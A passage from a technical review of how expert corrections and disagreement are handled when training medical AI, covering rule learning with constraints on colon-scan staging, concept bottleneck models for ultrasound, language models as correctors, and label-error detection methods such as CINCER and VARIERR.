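| Tumour touches fat, and scan contains mucosa | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contains tumour and mucosa | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the developer lets a rule wrongly cover one scan, Aleph keeps the rule "contains tumour". It then sets aside the pT3 scans this rule covers and repeats the process on any that remain. If a scan fits no general rule, Aleph adds it to the model as an individual exception.

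Without that tolerance, Aleph would choose "tumour touches fat" and store scans 5 and 6 as exceptions. In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that strict rule learning is sensitive to wrong labels, but they see this as an advantage because the errors show up in the rules, where a user can find them.

### From a marked phrase to a constraint

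Schmid and Finzel call their training loop *mutual explanation*, because the expert's corrections also serve as explanations to the model. In their prototype, LearnWithME, it has six steps:

1. The program classifies a new scan.
2. The pathologist accepts the class, changes it or asks for an explanation.
3. The program translates its reasons into sentences. These can cover all the rules for a class, a single rule, or the facts that made a rule apply to this scan.
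4. The pathologist marks the faulty part.
5. The interface turns the mark into a constraint.
6. Aleph searches again, but only among rules that satisfy the constraints.

Bruckert and colleagues argue that this suits medical experts, who find it easier to say why one case belongs to a diagnosis than to describe the diagnosis completely.

In the example, a pathologist would object that "contains tumour" is too general, since it covers scan 3, where the tumour has not reached the fat. The repair is to require contact. In simplified notation, the constraint is:

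`false :- hypothesis(pT3(Scan), Conditions), not(requires_contact(Conditions)).`

The constraint excludes any rule for pT3 that does not require a tumour to touch fat. This eliminates "contains tumour" and leaves "tumour touches fat" as the best rule.

A rule can also be too specific. "Tumour touches fat, and scan contains mucosa" misses scan 2 only because that sample includes no mucosa, the inner lining. The pathologist would mark mucosa as irrelevant, and a constraint forbidding it as a condition would again lead to "tumour touches fat".

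The prototype tested repairs only for rules that were too general. A talk that year, *Learning Expressive First Order Rules* (Finzel, 2019), described two kinds of constraint, both of which made rules more specific. One restricts the conditions in a rule, and the other restricts what a variable can represent, for example by changing "the tumour touches some tissue" to "the tumour touches fat".

*Rapid Image Labeling via Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023) describes a system from the 1990s that already asked users whether a learned rule was correct and, if they said no, searched for another. A constraint gives the learner more information than a yes-or-no answer because it also specifies what was wrong with the rule. An expert cannot foresee every constraint a learner might need, so the system in *One-Shot Induction of Generalized Logical Concepts via Human Guidance* (2019) proposes constraints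 and asks the user which is more useful.

### Scans that change class

Changing the rule from "contains tumour" to "tumour touches fat" reclassifies scans 3, 5 and 6 as not pT3. This matches scan 3's label, but scans 5 and 6 are labelled pT3. The pathologist now has to change either those two labels or the rule.

If the two labels were accidental errors, the pathologist can correct them, and a single constraint will have revealed both. Finzel's 2024 article reports that constraints are especially helpful in cases like this, where one constraint can filter out all the noise.

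The labels may also be right, perhaps because whoever staged the two tumours saw them reach the fat in another slice of the sample. The developer would then have to add that information to the background knowledge or relax the constraint, which applies to every rule for pT3, to allow a different rule for such cases.

Counting matched labels does not settle which rule to use. "Contains tumour" matched five of the six labels and "tumour touches fat" matches only four, so the correction appears to have made the model worse. If the pathologist relabels scans 5 and 6, the new rule matches all six, although nobody has learned anything about the tissue. When a label is contested, it is safer to keep the original and record that it conflicts with the rule. Otherwise, one pathologist's rule would overwrite other pathologists' diagnoses, and the changed labels would then seem to confirm the rule.

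### What the Bamberg group has tested

Schmid and Finzel tried their method on a small artificial dataset with planted label errors. The constraints reduced false positives, and there were signs that the expert would need to make fewer corrections, but learning took more computation. The drop in false positives is unsurprising, because adding conditions makes a rule cover fewer cases. The planted errors also made the task easier than it would be with real scans, where a label that conflicts with a pathologist's rule may be evidence against the rule.

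Finzel's 2019 master's thesis covers the constraints in more depth, but the University of Bamberg's *Bettina Finzel* page lists it as unpublished. In a talk that year, she concluded that the approach helps to identify noise in medical data. She contrasted two explanations for why a sample is cancerous, one citing fascia, a sheet of connective tissue, and the other citing a tumour. She also listed computing time and how to derive general constraints from feedback as unsolved problems. Students at Bamberg later wrote theses on both, one on speeding up Aleph (2020) and one on adding global constraints to LearnWithME (2021).

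By 2024, Finzel was cautious about corrections, writing in an article on the project's lessons that they improve models in certain cases, "although probably limited in number". They can do harm if they are biased or uncertain, or if they contradict parts of the model needed to recognise other classes. But she considers constraints useful for exploring how a model behaves, even when they don't improve it.

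The group has also applied rule learning to neural networks. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues describe CoReX, a system that identifies visual features, or concepts, that a trained image network uses and works out how they lie relative to each other. Aleph then learns rules that reproduce the network's answers. On test images of colon tissue, the rules matched the network's answer 99.8% of the time.

Despite that agreement, the rules may not describe what the network depends on. On the colon images, the researchers disabled the network's less relevant concepts and measured an F1 of 0.937, which did not change when they also disabled the seven concepts that appeared in the rules. The rules described the network better on faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the right or wrong places, where disabling the concepts in the rules cut F1 from 0.992 to 0.669.

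Finzel, Hilme and colleagues also tried a constraint on rules that imitate a network, which sorted photographs of faces into male and female. One of the rules used an artefact at the border of the image. They forbade the use of this artefact, and Aleph found new rules that covered all the same photographs except one outlier. The network itself did not change. A developer could correct it by disabling the artefact concept, but that would affect its predictions for every image.

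The team chose birds for a study with people because they expected experts to be easier to find than in fields such as medicine. Four bird experts ranked explanations of how a network told similar species apart, and they preferred highlighting combined with sentences to either alone. But their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (read much like kappa), was 0.70 for sparrows and only 0.18 for blackbirds. Even experts who agree on a species may therefore disagree about which explanation of it is useful.

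More recent work at Bamberg is broader. *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Slany, 2025) generalises CAIPI, the method that turns corrections into counterexamples. *Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks* (Finzel, 2025, republished by the university in 2026) proposes combining several explanation methods with user interaction and suitable tests.

### Constraints that contradict each other

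When experts disagree about a correction, penalizing the model's explanation produces a compromise that goes unreported, whereas a strict constraint allows no compromise. Suppose one pathologist requires every pT3 rule to include contact between tumour and fat, and another forbids this condition because they believe that cutting the sample often pushes the two tissues together. No rule can satisfy both, so Aleph would have to store every pT3 scan as an exception, and the developer would see that it had learned no general rule.

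The developer can then apply each pathologist's constraint separately. From the six scans, Aleph learns "tumour touches fat" when contact is required and "contains tumour" when contact is forbidden. The two rules label scans 3, 5 and 6 differently, so the pathologists know which scans to discuss.

Some conflicts, however, produce no contradiction. Suppose one pathologist requires contact with fat and the other requires a visible gap in the muscle layer. A rule that includes both conditions satisfies both constraints, but it covers only scans that meet both. The model would then miss tumours that only one of the pathologists would stage as pT3. Learning a separate set of rules for each pathologist would reveal this conflict too.

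How strictly the learner enforces a correction also matters. Müller, März and colleagues (2022), in *An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control*, use a weaker method in a program that inspects metal castings. If an inspector agrees that a part is defective but rejects the reason, the program adds an imaginary part to the training data. This part fits the rejected reason, has no other properties and is labelled "ok". A rule based on that reason now makes one more error, which counts against the rule but doesn't forbid it. Müller and colleagues allowed each rule up to ten such errors, so a single objection might change nothing. If one inspector rejects a reason and others accept it, the learner weighs up the examples, and the result doesn't show that the inspectors disagreed, much as with a penalty.

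The method also works only for parts that the program labels defective. The program's rules describe defects, so it labels a part "ok" when no rule applies, and the inspector then has no rule to reject.

Finzel's 2024 article suggests combining hard constraints with soft ones, which a model can violate for a penalty. Soft constraints would limit the damage from a mistaken correction, but they would also bring back the unreported compromise. Developers could apply hard constraints first to find the contradictions, and soften the constraints only after the experts have seen where they disagree.

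### Someone has to supply the relations

Aleph can learn that a tumour touches fat only if its background knowledge contains tumours, fat and contact. Before it can learn anything from a colon scan, a person or a neural network has to outline each tissue, and someone has to define every relation. Under the definition of "touches" given above, an outlining error that left a one-pixel gap between the tumour and the fat would change the scan's class.

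Müller and colleagues' program illustrates the work involved. They outlined the flaws by hand on 86 of their 7,348 images of castings and used these to train a network to find flaws in the rest. They then chose which properties to record, such as a flaw's size, roundness and distance from the centre, and set the boundaries between "small", "medium" and "large" themselves. The network's outlines were blurrier than the hand-drawn ones, so using both kinds together would have required rescaling.

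After this preparation, Aleph produced three rules in less than ten seconds, fast enough to retrain after each correction. The rules were 98% accurate, but the researchers had labelled the 86 parts "more-or-less arbitrarily" for the demonstration, so this accuracy is weak evidence of how well the program would judge real defects. The researchers had not yet tested the program with users.

CoReX avoids hand-drawn outlines by taking its concepts from the network, but someone still has to look at sample images and name each concept. It can also leave out a concept that matters. In one photograph of a teapot, the spout was not among the most relevant concepts, so the rules did not classify the image as a teapot, although the network did.

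Users can sometimes add missing background knowledge. *SWIRL* (2025), a system that sorts the warnings software tools produce about program code, lets a user highlight an important expression in the code, then adds it to the background knowledge for use in later rules. A pathologist could similarly outline a structure that the rules do not yet mention, but this would help only if the program could then find the structure in other scans.

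Experts may also dispute the facts in the background knowledge. Two pathologists might both accept the rule "tumour touches fat", but one might outline a strand of cells at the tumour's edge as cancer and the other as inflamed tissue. A constraint on the rule cannot resolve this disagreement. If the background knowledge contains only one pathologist's outline, the disagreement is lost before Aleph starts to learn. A developer could keep both outlines and apply the rule to each to see whether the disputed strand changes the stage.

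## Correcting named concepts and written reasoning

Aleph could learn rules about colon scans only after someone had supplied the facts, such as which areas were tumour. A *concept bottleneck model* predicts such facts, called named concepts, from the image and then computes the diagnosis from them. A user who thinks a concept is wrong can overwrite it and see how the diagnosis changes.

### A breast-ultrasound example

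Radiologists describe a lump on a breast ultrasound in a standard vocabulary called BI-RADS, which covers its shape, margin and orientation, among other features. Suppose a model estimates how likely three of these features are, multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

| Concept | Model's estimate | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
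| Indistinct margin | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Taller than wide | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The contributions add up to 1.7. The model subtracts a constant, here 2.5, to get a score of −0.8. The usual formula for turning a score *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), gives a 31% chance of cancer.

A radiologist who sees that the margin is indistinct changes 0.2 to 1. The score rises by (1 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.6, to 0.8, and the chance of cancer becomes 69%. A colleague who considers the margin sharp would enter 0 and get 23%. The two can therefore see how much the diagnosis depends on the feature they dispute, which they could not learn from a highlighted region.

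### Repairing a prediction or the model

Overwriting a concept corrects one prediction but leaves the model unchanged, so the model will probably misjudge the next similar margin. To change the model, a developer has to retrain it. If the model misreads margins, the part that predicts concepts from images needs retraining on the corrected examples. If it reads margins correctly but gives them too little weight, the final layer needs to change.

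In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) tested overwriting alone on masses and calcifications (calcium deposits) in mammograms and on nodules in lung CT scans. Because concept labels are expensive, they trained their model with labels for only 10% of the patients. For the rest, they used figures on how often each concept occurs in benign and malignant cases. Replacing every wrong concept prediction with the concept's recorded value raised the AUC for diagnosis from 0.825 to 0.836 for masses, from 0.767 to 0.801 for calcifications and from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules.

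These corrections were idealised, because a program had advance information about which predictions were wrong. The gain of 0.139 for lung nodules is also partly circular. A nodule counted as malignant if radiologists' median malignancy rating was above 3, and most of the concepts also came from radiologists' ratings. Correcting the concepts therefore brought the model closer to the opinions that defined the right answer. Ma and Gilhuijs left out nodules with a median rating of exactly 3, where disputes are most likely.

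In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) also retrained a model, using ovarian ultrasound images from the Mayo Clinic and 34 concepts such as solid components and fluid in the abdomen. For each case the model got wrong, a program ranked the concepts by their influence on the score for the correct diagnosis. It then switched the top ones on or off until the model gave the correct diagnosis. The team retrained the model's final layer on the switched concepts.

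Accuracy stayed at 0.850 on one test set and rose from 0.740 to 0.753 on a harder one, drawn from a different distribution than the training data. That rise is about eight more correct diagnoses in 644 cases, and the AUC remained at 0.839. On a public collection of chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 57% to 59%.

Clinicians helped choose the concepts and reviewed the results, but a program made the corrections. It had the right diagnosis and accepted any concept values that produced it, even if they contradicted the image. It stopped as soon as the diagnosis was right, so the final layer already classified the new examples correctly. This may be why retraining changed so little. Because the team did not retrain the part that predicts concepts from the image, the model would keep getting the same concepts wrong.

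The method is especially unsuitable for contested labels. If two radiologists disagree about a diagnosis, the program will change the concepts to fit whichever diagnosis is in the dataset, even though the radiologists may have agreed on the concepts.

### Missing concepts and hidden information

A user can overwrite only the concepts on the list. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) shows the consequences with pictures of cartoon robots, whose body parts determine which of two invented types they belong to. An ordinary neural network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A concept bottleneck model that used exactly the concepts in the true rule reached 92.0% once every concept was correct.

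In a second version, the concept list contained only the six foot shapes in the training pictures, although the test pictures had ten. With every listed concept corrected, accuracy was 85.7% overall and 77% for robots with an unlisted foot shape. The rule depended on whether a foot was pointed or flat, and users had no way to enter that information for an unlisted shape. A radiologist who relies on a sign that the developers left off the list would have the same problem.

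True corrections can even make a model worse. A model predicts each concept as a number such as 0.73, and during training the exact number can come to carry information about the answer that is unrelated to the named concept, a problem called *leakage*. When a program had labelled the robots' concepts for training, correcting every concept lowered one model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To confirm the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own estimates to 0 or 1. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though rounding changed none of the model's answers about the concepts. The model also depended on information in the decimals, so the concepts were not a faithful explanation.

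Users may also want to correct the weights. Skirzyński and colleagues tested a plausible but mistaken rule that having knees must not count against one of the robot types. The model could only guess whether a robot had knees, so ignoring them improved its accuracy before any corrections. But knees were the concept that most often needed correcting. With the rule, correcting every concept raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight without it. A developer who tested the model only before corrections would have kept the mistaken rule.

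### Training on wrong concept labels

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong concept labels affect a model that identifies 200 bird species from concepts such as back colour. They randomly flipped a share of the yes-or-no concept labels before training.

| Concept labels flipped | Accuracy without corrections | Accuracy with every concept corrected |
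|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

A model trained with 40% of the labels flipped was still less accurate after every concept was corrected than the cleanly trained model with no corrections. Overwriting the concepts gives the final layer the right values, but that layer learned its weights from wrong ones. For one species of sparrow, a grey back was among the most important concepts after clean training but had almost no weight after training with the flipped labels.

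To compare these figures with disagreement among doctors, we can convert noise rates to kappa. If two annotators each flip a share *f* of the labels for a concept present in half of the images, their expected kappa is (1 − 2*f*)², which is 0.36 when *f* is 20% and 0.04 when it is 40%. The two teams who described melanomas in Sanz-Motilva and colleagues' study had an average kappa of 0.5, which corresponds to flipping about 15% of the labels. In the bird experiment, that much noise would lower accuracy without corrections by roughly 20 points but do little harm once every concept was corrected.

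Experts, however, disagree systematically. A pathologist with a low threshold for calling cells irregular will differ from colleagues in the same direction every time. A model can learn that threshold, whereas randomly flipped labels partly cancel out over many images. The bird experiment therefore gives only a rough idea of how disputed concept labels would affect a model.

Park and colleagues also entered wrong corrections on purpose. The model trained on clean labels lost little accuracy after a few of them, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more. Experts who dispute a concept during training may well dispute its corrections too, so noisy labels and wrong corrections are likely to occur together.

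### Harm, useful gain and starting point

An accurate correction can make a prediction worse, even when the model is faithful. For example, some benign lumps contain calcifications, which a model may count as evidence of cancer. If the model missed them, a radiologist who adds them will push the diagnosis toward cancer. Correcting only one of two errors that cancelled each other out can also make a prediction worse.

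Researchers have therefore designed training methods that reduce the harm from corrections. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, tested whether less harm means better corrected predictions. They measure predictions by their loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct diagnosis. *Harm* is the average increase in loss from corrections that make a prediction worse, counting the others as zero. *Useful gain* is the average decrease from corrections that make it better, again counting the others as zero. It follows that

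loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

Take three invented models and two patients who both have cancer. A radiologist corrects one concept for each patient.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cancer before correction, both patients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| First patient after correction | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second patient after correction | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
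| Harm | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Useful gain | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Average loss before correction | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Average loss after correction | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Models B and C both cause less harm than A, but neither is better. Model B hardly responds to corrections, so it also loses most of their benefit. Model C ends with the same predictions as A and shows no harm only because it started from worse ones.

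Lai and colleagues found the pattern of model B in breast ultrasound. They used three collections of images with expert labels for six BI-RADS features, and compared two ways of training a model to handle corrections. One minimised the average loss over the possible corrections to each image, and the other minimised the loss for the worst correction. They trained models on each of the seven combinations of the three collections and tested each combination on all three, which gave 21 comparisons. To isolate the response to corrections, they started both models from the uncorrected predictions of the model trained on the average loss.

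Worst-case training lowered harm in all 21 comparisons, but it always lowered useful gain by more, so the corrected predictions were worse every time. Where the models were trained and tested on the same single collection, harm fell by 0.008, 0.020 and 0.039, and useful gain fell by 0.017, 0.039 and 0.073. For a benign lump that Lai and colleagues present as typical, correcting the shape or margin helped the worst-case model about half as much as the other model, while correcting the calcifications harmed both equally. Worst-case training had mostly made the model less responsive to corrections, including those that would have helped.

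The 21 comparisons overlap in their images and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies. On 146 cases the team had held back, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The models were also poor at predicting concepts. On one collection, they did worse on every feature than always guessing the most common value. Worst-case training did more harm than good only where the concept predictions were poor, so the problem might not occur with better models. The starting predictions can also matter, since one related comparison reversed when both models started from the worst-case model's predictions.

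Lai and colleagues found the same pattern as in model C when they used photographs of birds. A training penalty on harm reduced harm for all 80 sets of concepts they tried, but the loss after partial or full correction was higher for all 80. Almost all of the difference in loss was present before anyone corrected a concept.

The audit treats both the diagnosis and the corrected concepts as known. In one of the ultrasound collections, two readers labelled the features separately and a senior reader adjudicated each disagreement, so the "correct" value of a disputed margin is the senior reader's opinion. A disputed diagnosis is a more serious problem, because it can determine whether a change counts as harm or gain. For the second patient in the table, lowering the probability of cancer from 0.5 to 0.4 is harmful if the patient has cancer but useful if the lump is benign. Developers could calculate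 harm and gain separately under each expert's diagnosis to see whether their choice of model depends on whose diagnosis they use.

### Language models as correctors

Experts' time is scarce, so some researchers have a language model make the corrections. Fel and colleagues did this for the chest-drain problem, with a classifier they trained on 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did.

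The researchers broke down the network's internal numbers into 12,288 features, each of which responds to some visual pattern, and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, then scored each feature from 0 to 10 for how spurious it was, without seeing any drain labels. The researchers used two versions of the instructions, one about tubes and lines and the other about any cue that is not itself evidence of a collapsed lung.

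The team used the features that scored at least 8 to rank 600 other X-rays by how strongly they showed such cues. They compared the network's internal numbers for the highest- and lowest-ranked X-rays, and penalised the classifier for relying on the differences.

They divided patients into four groups by whether they had a collapse and whether they had a drain, and reported accuracy for the worst group. It was 33.3% without correction and 56.0% for a classifier trained on data in which drains and collapses were unrelated. With the language model's judgements, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. Given the broader instructions, the language model also picked out heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and image borders, which is an advantage over methods that require someone to name the shortcut in advance.

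An accuracy of about 56% in the worst group is still far too low for medical use. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes the group's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers also still used drain labels to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose settings such as how many directions of difference to penalise.

A language model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its corrections are. In the robot experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues compared a language model with a simulated expert. Both answered about 80% of the questions about concepts correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model's only 11%. The expert was equally accurate on every concept, whereas the language model's answers about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, were no better than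 guesses. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, their gains swapped too.

A hospital would therefore need to check a language model's accuracy separately for each concept, particularly the ones its diagnostic model often gets wrong. This check requires correct answers, so it can't show whether the language model is right about a feature that experts dispute. On such features, its answers only add another opinion, and applying that opinion to every case could make the disagreement harder to notice.

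### Corrections to written reasoning

A clinician could also correct a language model's reasoning by rewriting it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on training models with such corrections is limited. Most of the published work uses edits to medical notes, simulated corrections, or reasoning that experts checked before training began.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Actionable Feedback*, a study of how clinicians edit notes drafted by a language model. They examined the assessment and plan section of 30,000 notes that a product had drafted from recorded consultations. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. For example, a clinician may add a test result that nobody mentioned during the consultation. The addition may be true, but a model trained on it could learn to make up test results.

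The team tested this on hospital discharge summaries. Real edits are not publicly available, so they had GPT-5.5 revise drafts to match summaries that clinicians had written for the same patients, and trained three small language models on the results. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. For one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, a measure of shared clinical content rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while a factual accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5.

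The researchers then had GPT-5.5 identify the edits that the patient's earlier notes did not support, and undid them before training. The models still improved on most measures of similarity to the clinicians' summaries, and mostly kept their accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they judged the original model more faithful to the records than the model trained on all edits. They judged the model trained on filtered edits at least as faithful as the original in nine of the ten.

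A second filter, which removed "personal" edits reflecting one clinician's preferences, was much less reliable. GPT-5.5 agreed with the nurse practitioners' majority on only 13 of 25 edits, and the nurse practitioners were unanimous on only 16. Jeong and colleagues note that changes to how confidently a note states something can be a matter of personal style. But if one doctor changes "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia" and another leaves it alone, they may disagree about the diagnosis. Discarding the edit as personal would remove that disagreement from the training data.

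Another system can turn corrections into reusable rules. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), clinicians can correct the values that a language model derives from clinical trial tables. The model then writes a program to reproduce the corrected values, and the system generally accepts the program only if it matches at least 90% of them, including some held back as a check. If two experts corrected similar values by different rules, a single program would probably fail this test, and the system would learn no rule from either expert. The experiment did not test this, because it used reference answers in place of experts' corrections.

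In other projects, experts check reasoning before a model learns from it. For *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), a language model wrote 20,000 explanations of rare-disease diagnoses, and clinicians reviewed only those flagged as high-risk or uncertain. The developers kept 16,977. *Building a Human-Verified Clinical Reasoning Dataset via a Human LLM Hybrid Pipeline* (2025) describes creating 30,000 medical questions and answers with repeated expert review. There is some evidence that expert review helps. In *S-Chain* (2025), models trained on expert-verified reasoning about medical images did 4–5% better than models trained on reasoning written by GPT-4.1. But those experts were annotating images, not responding to mistakes in the trained model's own reasoning.

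Experts can also write general criteria once instead of correcting individual answers. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026), five psychiatrists defined what makes a good answer to a psychiatric question. One model learned to score answers by these criteria, and its scores served as rewards for training a small language model. The small model's accuracy on 1,737 difficult exam-style questions rose from 24.76% to 30.40%, close to medical students' 30.85%.

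Lin and colleagues also checked the scoring model against three clinicians on pairs of answers. When both the model and the clinicians' consensus had a preference, they chose the same answer in 100% of pairs for clarity and 97.2% for organisation, but only 71.7% for clinical accuracy and completeness. The scoring model was least reliable on the criterion that matters most for a diagnosis. The psychiatrists' shared criteria also do not specify how a model should answer when two psychiatrists would apply them differently to the same patient.

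## Using reasons to tell label errors from real disagreement

Experts' reasons sometimes show whether anybody made a mistake on a disputed label, which their votes alone don't. A radiologist asked to explain a label may look again and realise that it was meant for another patient's X-ray, in which case the developer can safely change it. How much the reasons help depends on who gives them and who checks them.

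### Checking a suspicious label against an earlier case

*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) describes CINCER, a program that looks for wrong labels as new cases arrive. Earlier programs of this kind asked the annotator to recheck only the new case, so a wrong label already in the training data stayed there and could lead the model to accept similar mistakes later. CINCER also shows the annotator an earlier case that may be the source of the problem.

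CINCER first calculates a margin, which is the probability the model gives to its own answer minus the probability it gives to the new label. If a radiologist labels an X-ray "no collapsed lung" and the model gives that label a probability of 0.2 and "collapsed lung" a probability of 0.8, the margin is 0.6. In the experiments, CINCER flagged any case with a margin of at least 0.2.

The program then picks a *contrasting example*, a training case that lowers the probability the model gives the new label. (The paper calls this a counter-example, but it is a real case, unlike the edited copies that CAIPI makes.) Ideally, the program would remove each earlier case in turn, retrain the model and measure how much the probability of the new label rose. If removing one X-ray raised the probability of "no collapsed lung" from 0.2 to 0.3, and removing any other raised it less, that X-ray would be the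 contrasting example.

Retraining for every earlier case would take far too long, so CINCER estimates the effect with influence functions. The score for earlier case *k* is

−gᵀ F⁻¹ gₖ

where g is the gradient of the new case's prediction error with respect to the model's parameters, gₖ is the same gradient for the earlier case, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which accounts for how strongly the predictions depend on each parameter. The score is high when the two cases pull the parameters in opposite directions, so that fitting one makes the error on the other worse. The usual formula has a different matrix in place of F, but it ranked the cases unreliably when some labels were wrong. CINCER considers only earlier cases whose label matches the model's answer, so that the annotator can see why the example counts against the new label.

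The annotator can then relabel the new case, the earlier one or both, and the program retrains the model.

Teso and colleagues tested this on five datasets, including breast tumour records and handwritten digits, after randomly changing 20% of the training labels. CINCER corrected between 33% and 80% more labels than two simpler versions, one that showed no contrasting example and one that deleted the example when the annotator confirmed the new label. With a similar number of questions, it detected about 75% of the wrong labels, while the other methods detected 50%. Only about 5% of its questions concerned a pair in which neither label was wrong.

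Random mistakes are relatively easy to find because most similar cases still have the right label. But if a hospital's radiologists have all misread the same kind of line, the contrasting example may be one of a group of mislabeled examples, and correcting one will change little. Teso and colleagues therefore suggest extending the method to correct groups of examples.

A biased model can also pull disputed labels toward its own answers. Suppose 100 X-rays show an ambiguous line, and radiologists have labelled 50 of them "collapsed lung" and 50 "no collapsed lung". The model leans toward "collapsed lung" on all of them, perhaps because the X-rays also show drains. The margin test flags only the 50 labels that disagree with the model. A reviewer who is equally likely to give either answer changes 25 of them, leaving 75 labels for a collapse and 25 against. The labels shift toward the model's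 answer even though the reviewer is unbiased, because only labels that disagreed with the model were reviewed.

The contrasting examples can offset this. Each has the label "collapsed lung", so if they are equally ambiguous, the reviewer will change about half of their labels too. But if the model keeps citing clear cases of collapse, the reviewer will leave those labels unchanged and the labels overall will drift. Developers could detect this drift by also getting second opinions on a random sample of unflagged cases.

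### Naming the difference between two cases

The annotator may decide that both labels are right because the two patients differ in a relevant way. CINCER cannot record that difference. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that asks for it. The program predicts a label and cites an earlier case with that label as its reason. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and a feature that separates the two cases.

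In their example, the program classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and, unlike a horse, lives in water. In *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Sabato (2022) gives a medical example in which an expert uses a blood test result to explain why two similar patients have different conditions.

The feature only has to separate a group that includes seahorses from a group that includes horses, not all fish from all mammals. The program keeps a rule for each group encountered so far and adds a condition to a rule that gives a wrong answer. The rule based on the horse becomes "mammal, unless it lives in water". Dolphins will later need their own rule because they are mammals that live in water.

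Suppose the cases fall into *m* groups, each with a single label, and one feature is enough to separate any two groups with different labels. The program then needs at most *m* rules with at most *m* conditions each. Every mistake adds a condition, so the program can make at most *m*² mistakes. With ten groups, the limit is 100 mistakes, however many features the cases have. In one run on 101 animals with 21 features, the program made 14 mistakes before its rules settled, although the separating features were picked at random from the valid ones rather than by a person.

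This guarantee assumes that the teacher never makes a mistake. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, show that the program cannot simply accept mistakes as correct and create more groups to fit them. In the worst case, a single group with exceptions turns into more groups than there are features, which makes the guarantee useless. They instead have the program add a condition only after the teacher has cited the same feature more often than mistakes could explain, and delete rules that get too long.

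Sabato's later algorithm drops the waiting and relies on deletion. With *m* groups and *k* exceptions, meaning cases where the teacher's label or feature doesn't fit the groups, it makes at most

m(m − 1) + mk

mistakes. For ten groups and five exceptions this is 140, whereas the 2020 guarantee allows up to 915.

Neither algorithm is designed for teachers who disagree. Suppose ten groups fit one pathologist's answers perfectly, and a colleague who shares the teaching gives answers that don't fit the groups in 100 of 1,000 cases. The formula's limit is then 1,090 mistakes, more than the number of cases, so it guarantees nothing. Dasgupta and Sabato also treat repeated use of one feature as a sign that it is valid, on the assumption that exceptions will seldom share a feature. That is reasonable for slips, but not when the teachers belong to two schools of thought, because the colleague may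 cite the same feature every time.

### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

One way to separate slips from considered opinions is to show people their own reasons again later. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this with 500 pairs of short English texts. Four annotators decided whether the first text implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, producing 1,933 explanations in total.

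At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They made 7,732 judgements. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

In one pair, the first text stated that a newspaper's price for preprints may be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second stated that they can cost as much as $5.

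| Label | Annotator | Explanation, in short | Did the writer still accept it? | Other annotators who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implies | 4 | The price is five dollars | No | 0 of 3 |
| Neither | 1 | The text gives only a low price, not a high one | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Neither | 3 | The text gives no maximum | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradicts | 2 | The text mentions cents, not $5 | No | 2 of 3 |

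This looks like a three-way disagreement after the first round, but only "neither" is left after the second. The last row is less clear-cut because two colleagues accepted an explanation that its own writer had rejected. It is still an error under the researchers' definition, but a majority vote on the explanations would have kept it.

Of the 878 distinct labels given to the 500 pairs, 129 were errors. Removing them raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50. The average number of labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50. Much of the disagreement therefore did not come from errors that the annotators recognised. Keeping only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised alpha to 0.69. But this filter removes minority views by design, so the higher agreement is not evidence that the remaining labels are better.

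Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether they could find the errors without asking the original annotator. They ranked the labels from most to least suspicious and scored each ranking by average precision, which is 100% if all the errors come first. A random order scored 14.7%.

| Basis for the ranking | Average precision |
|---|---|
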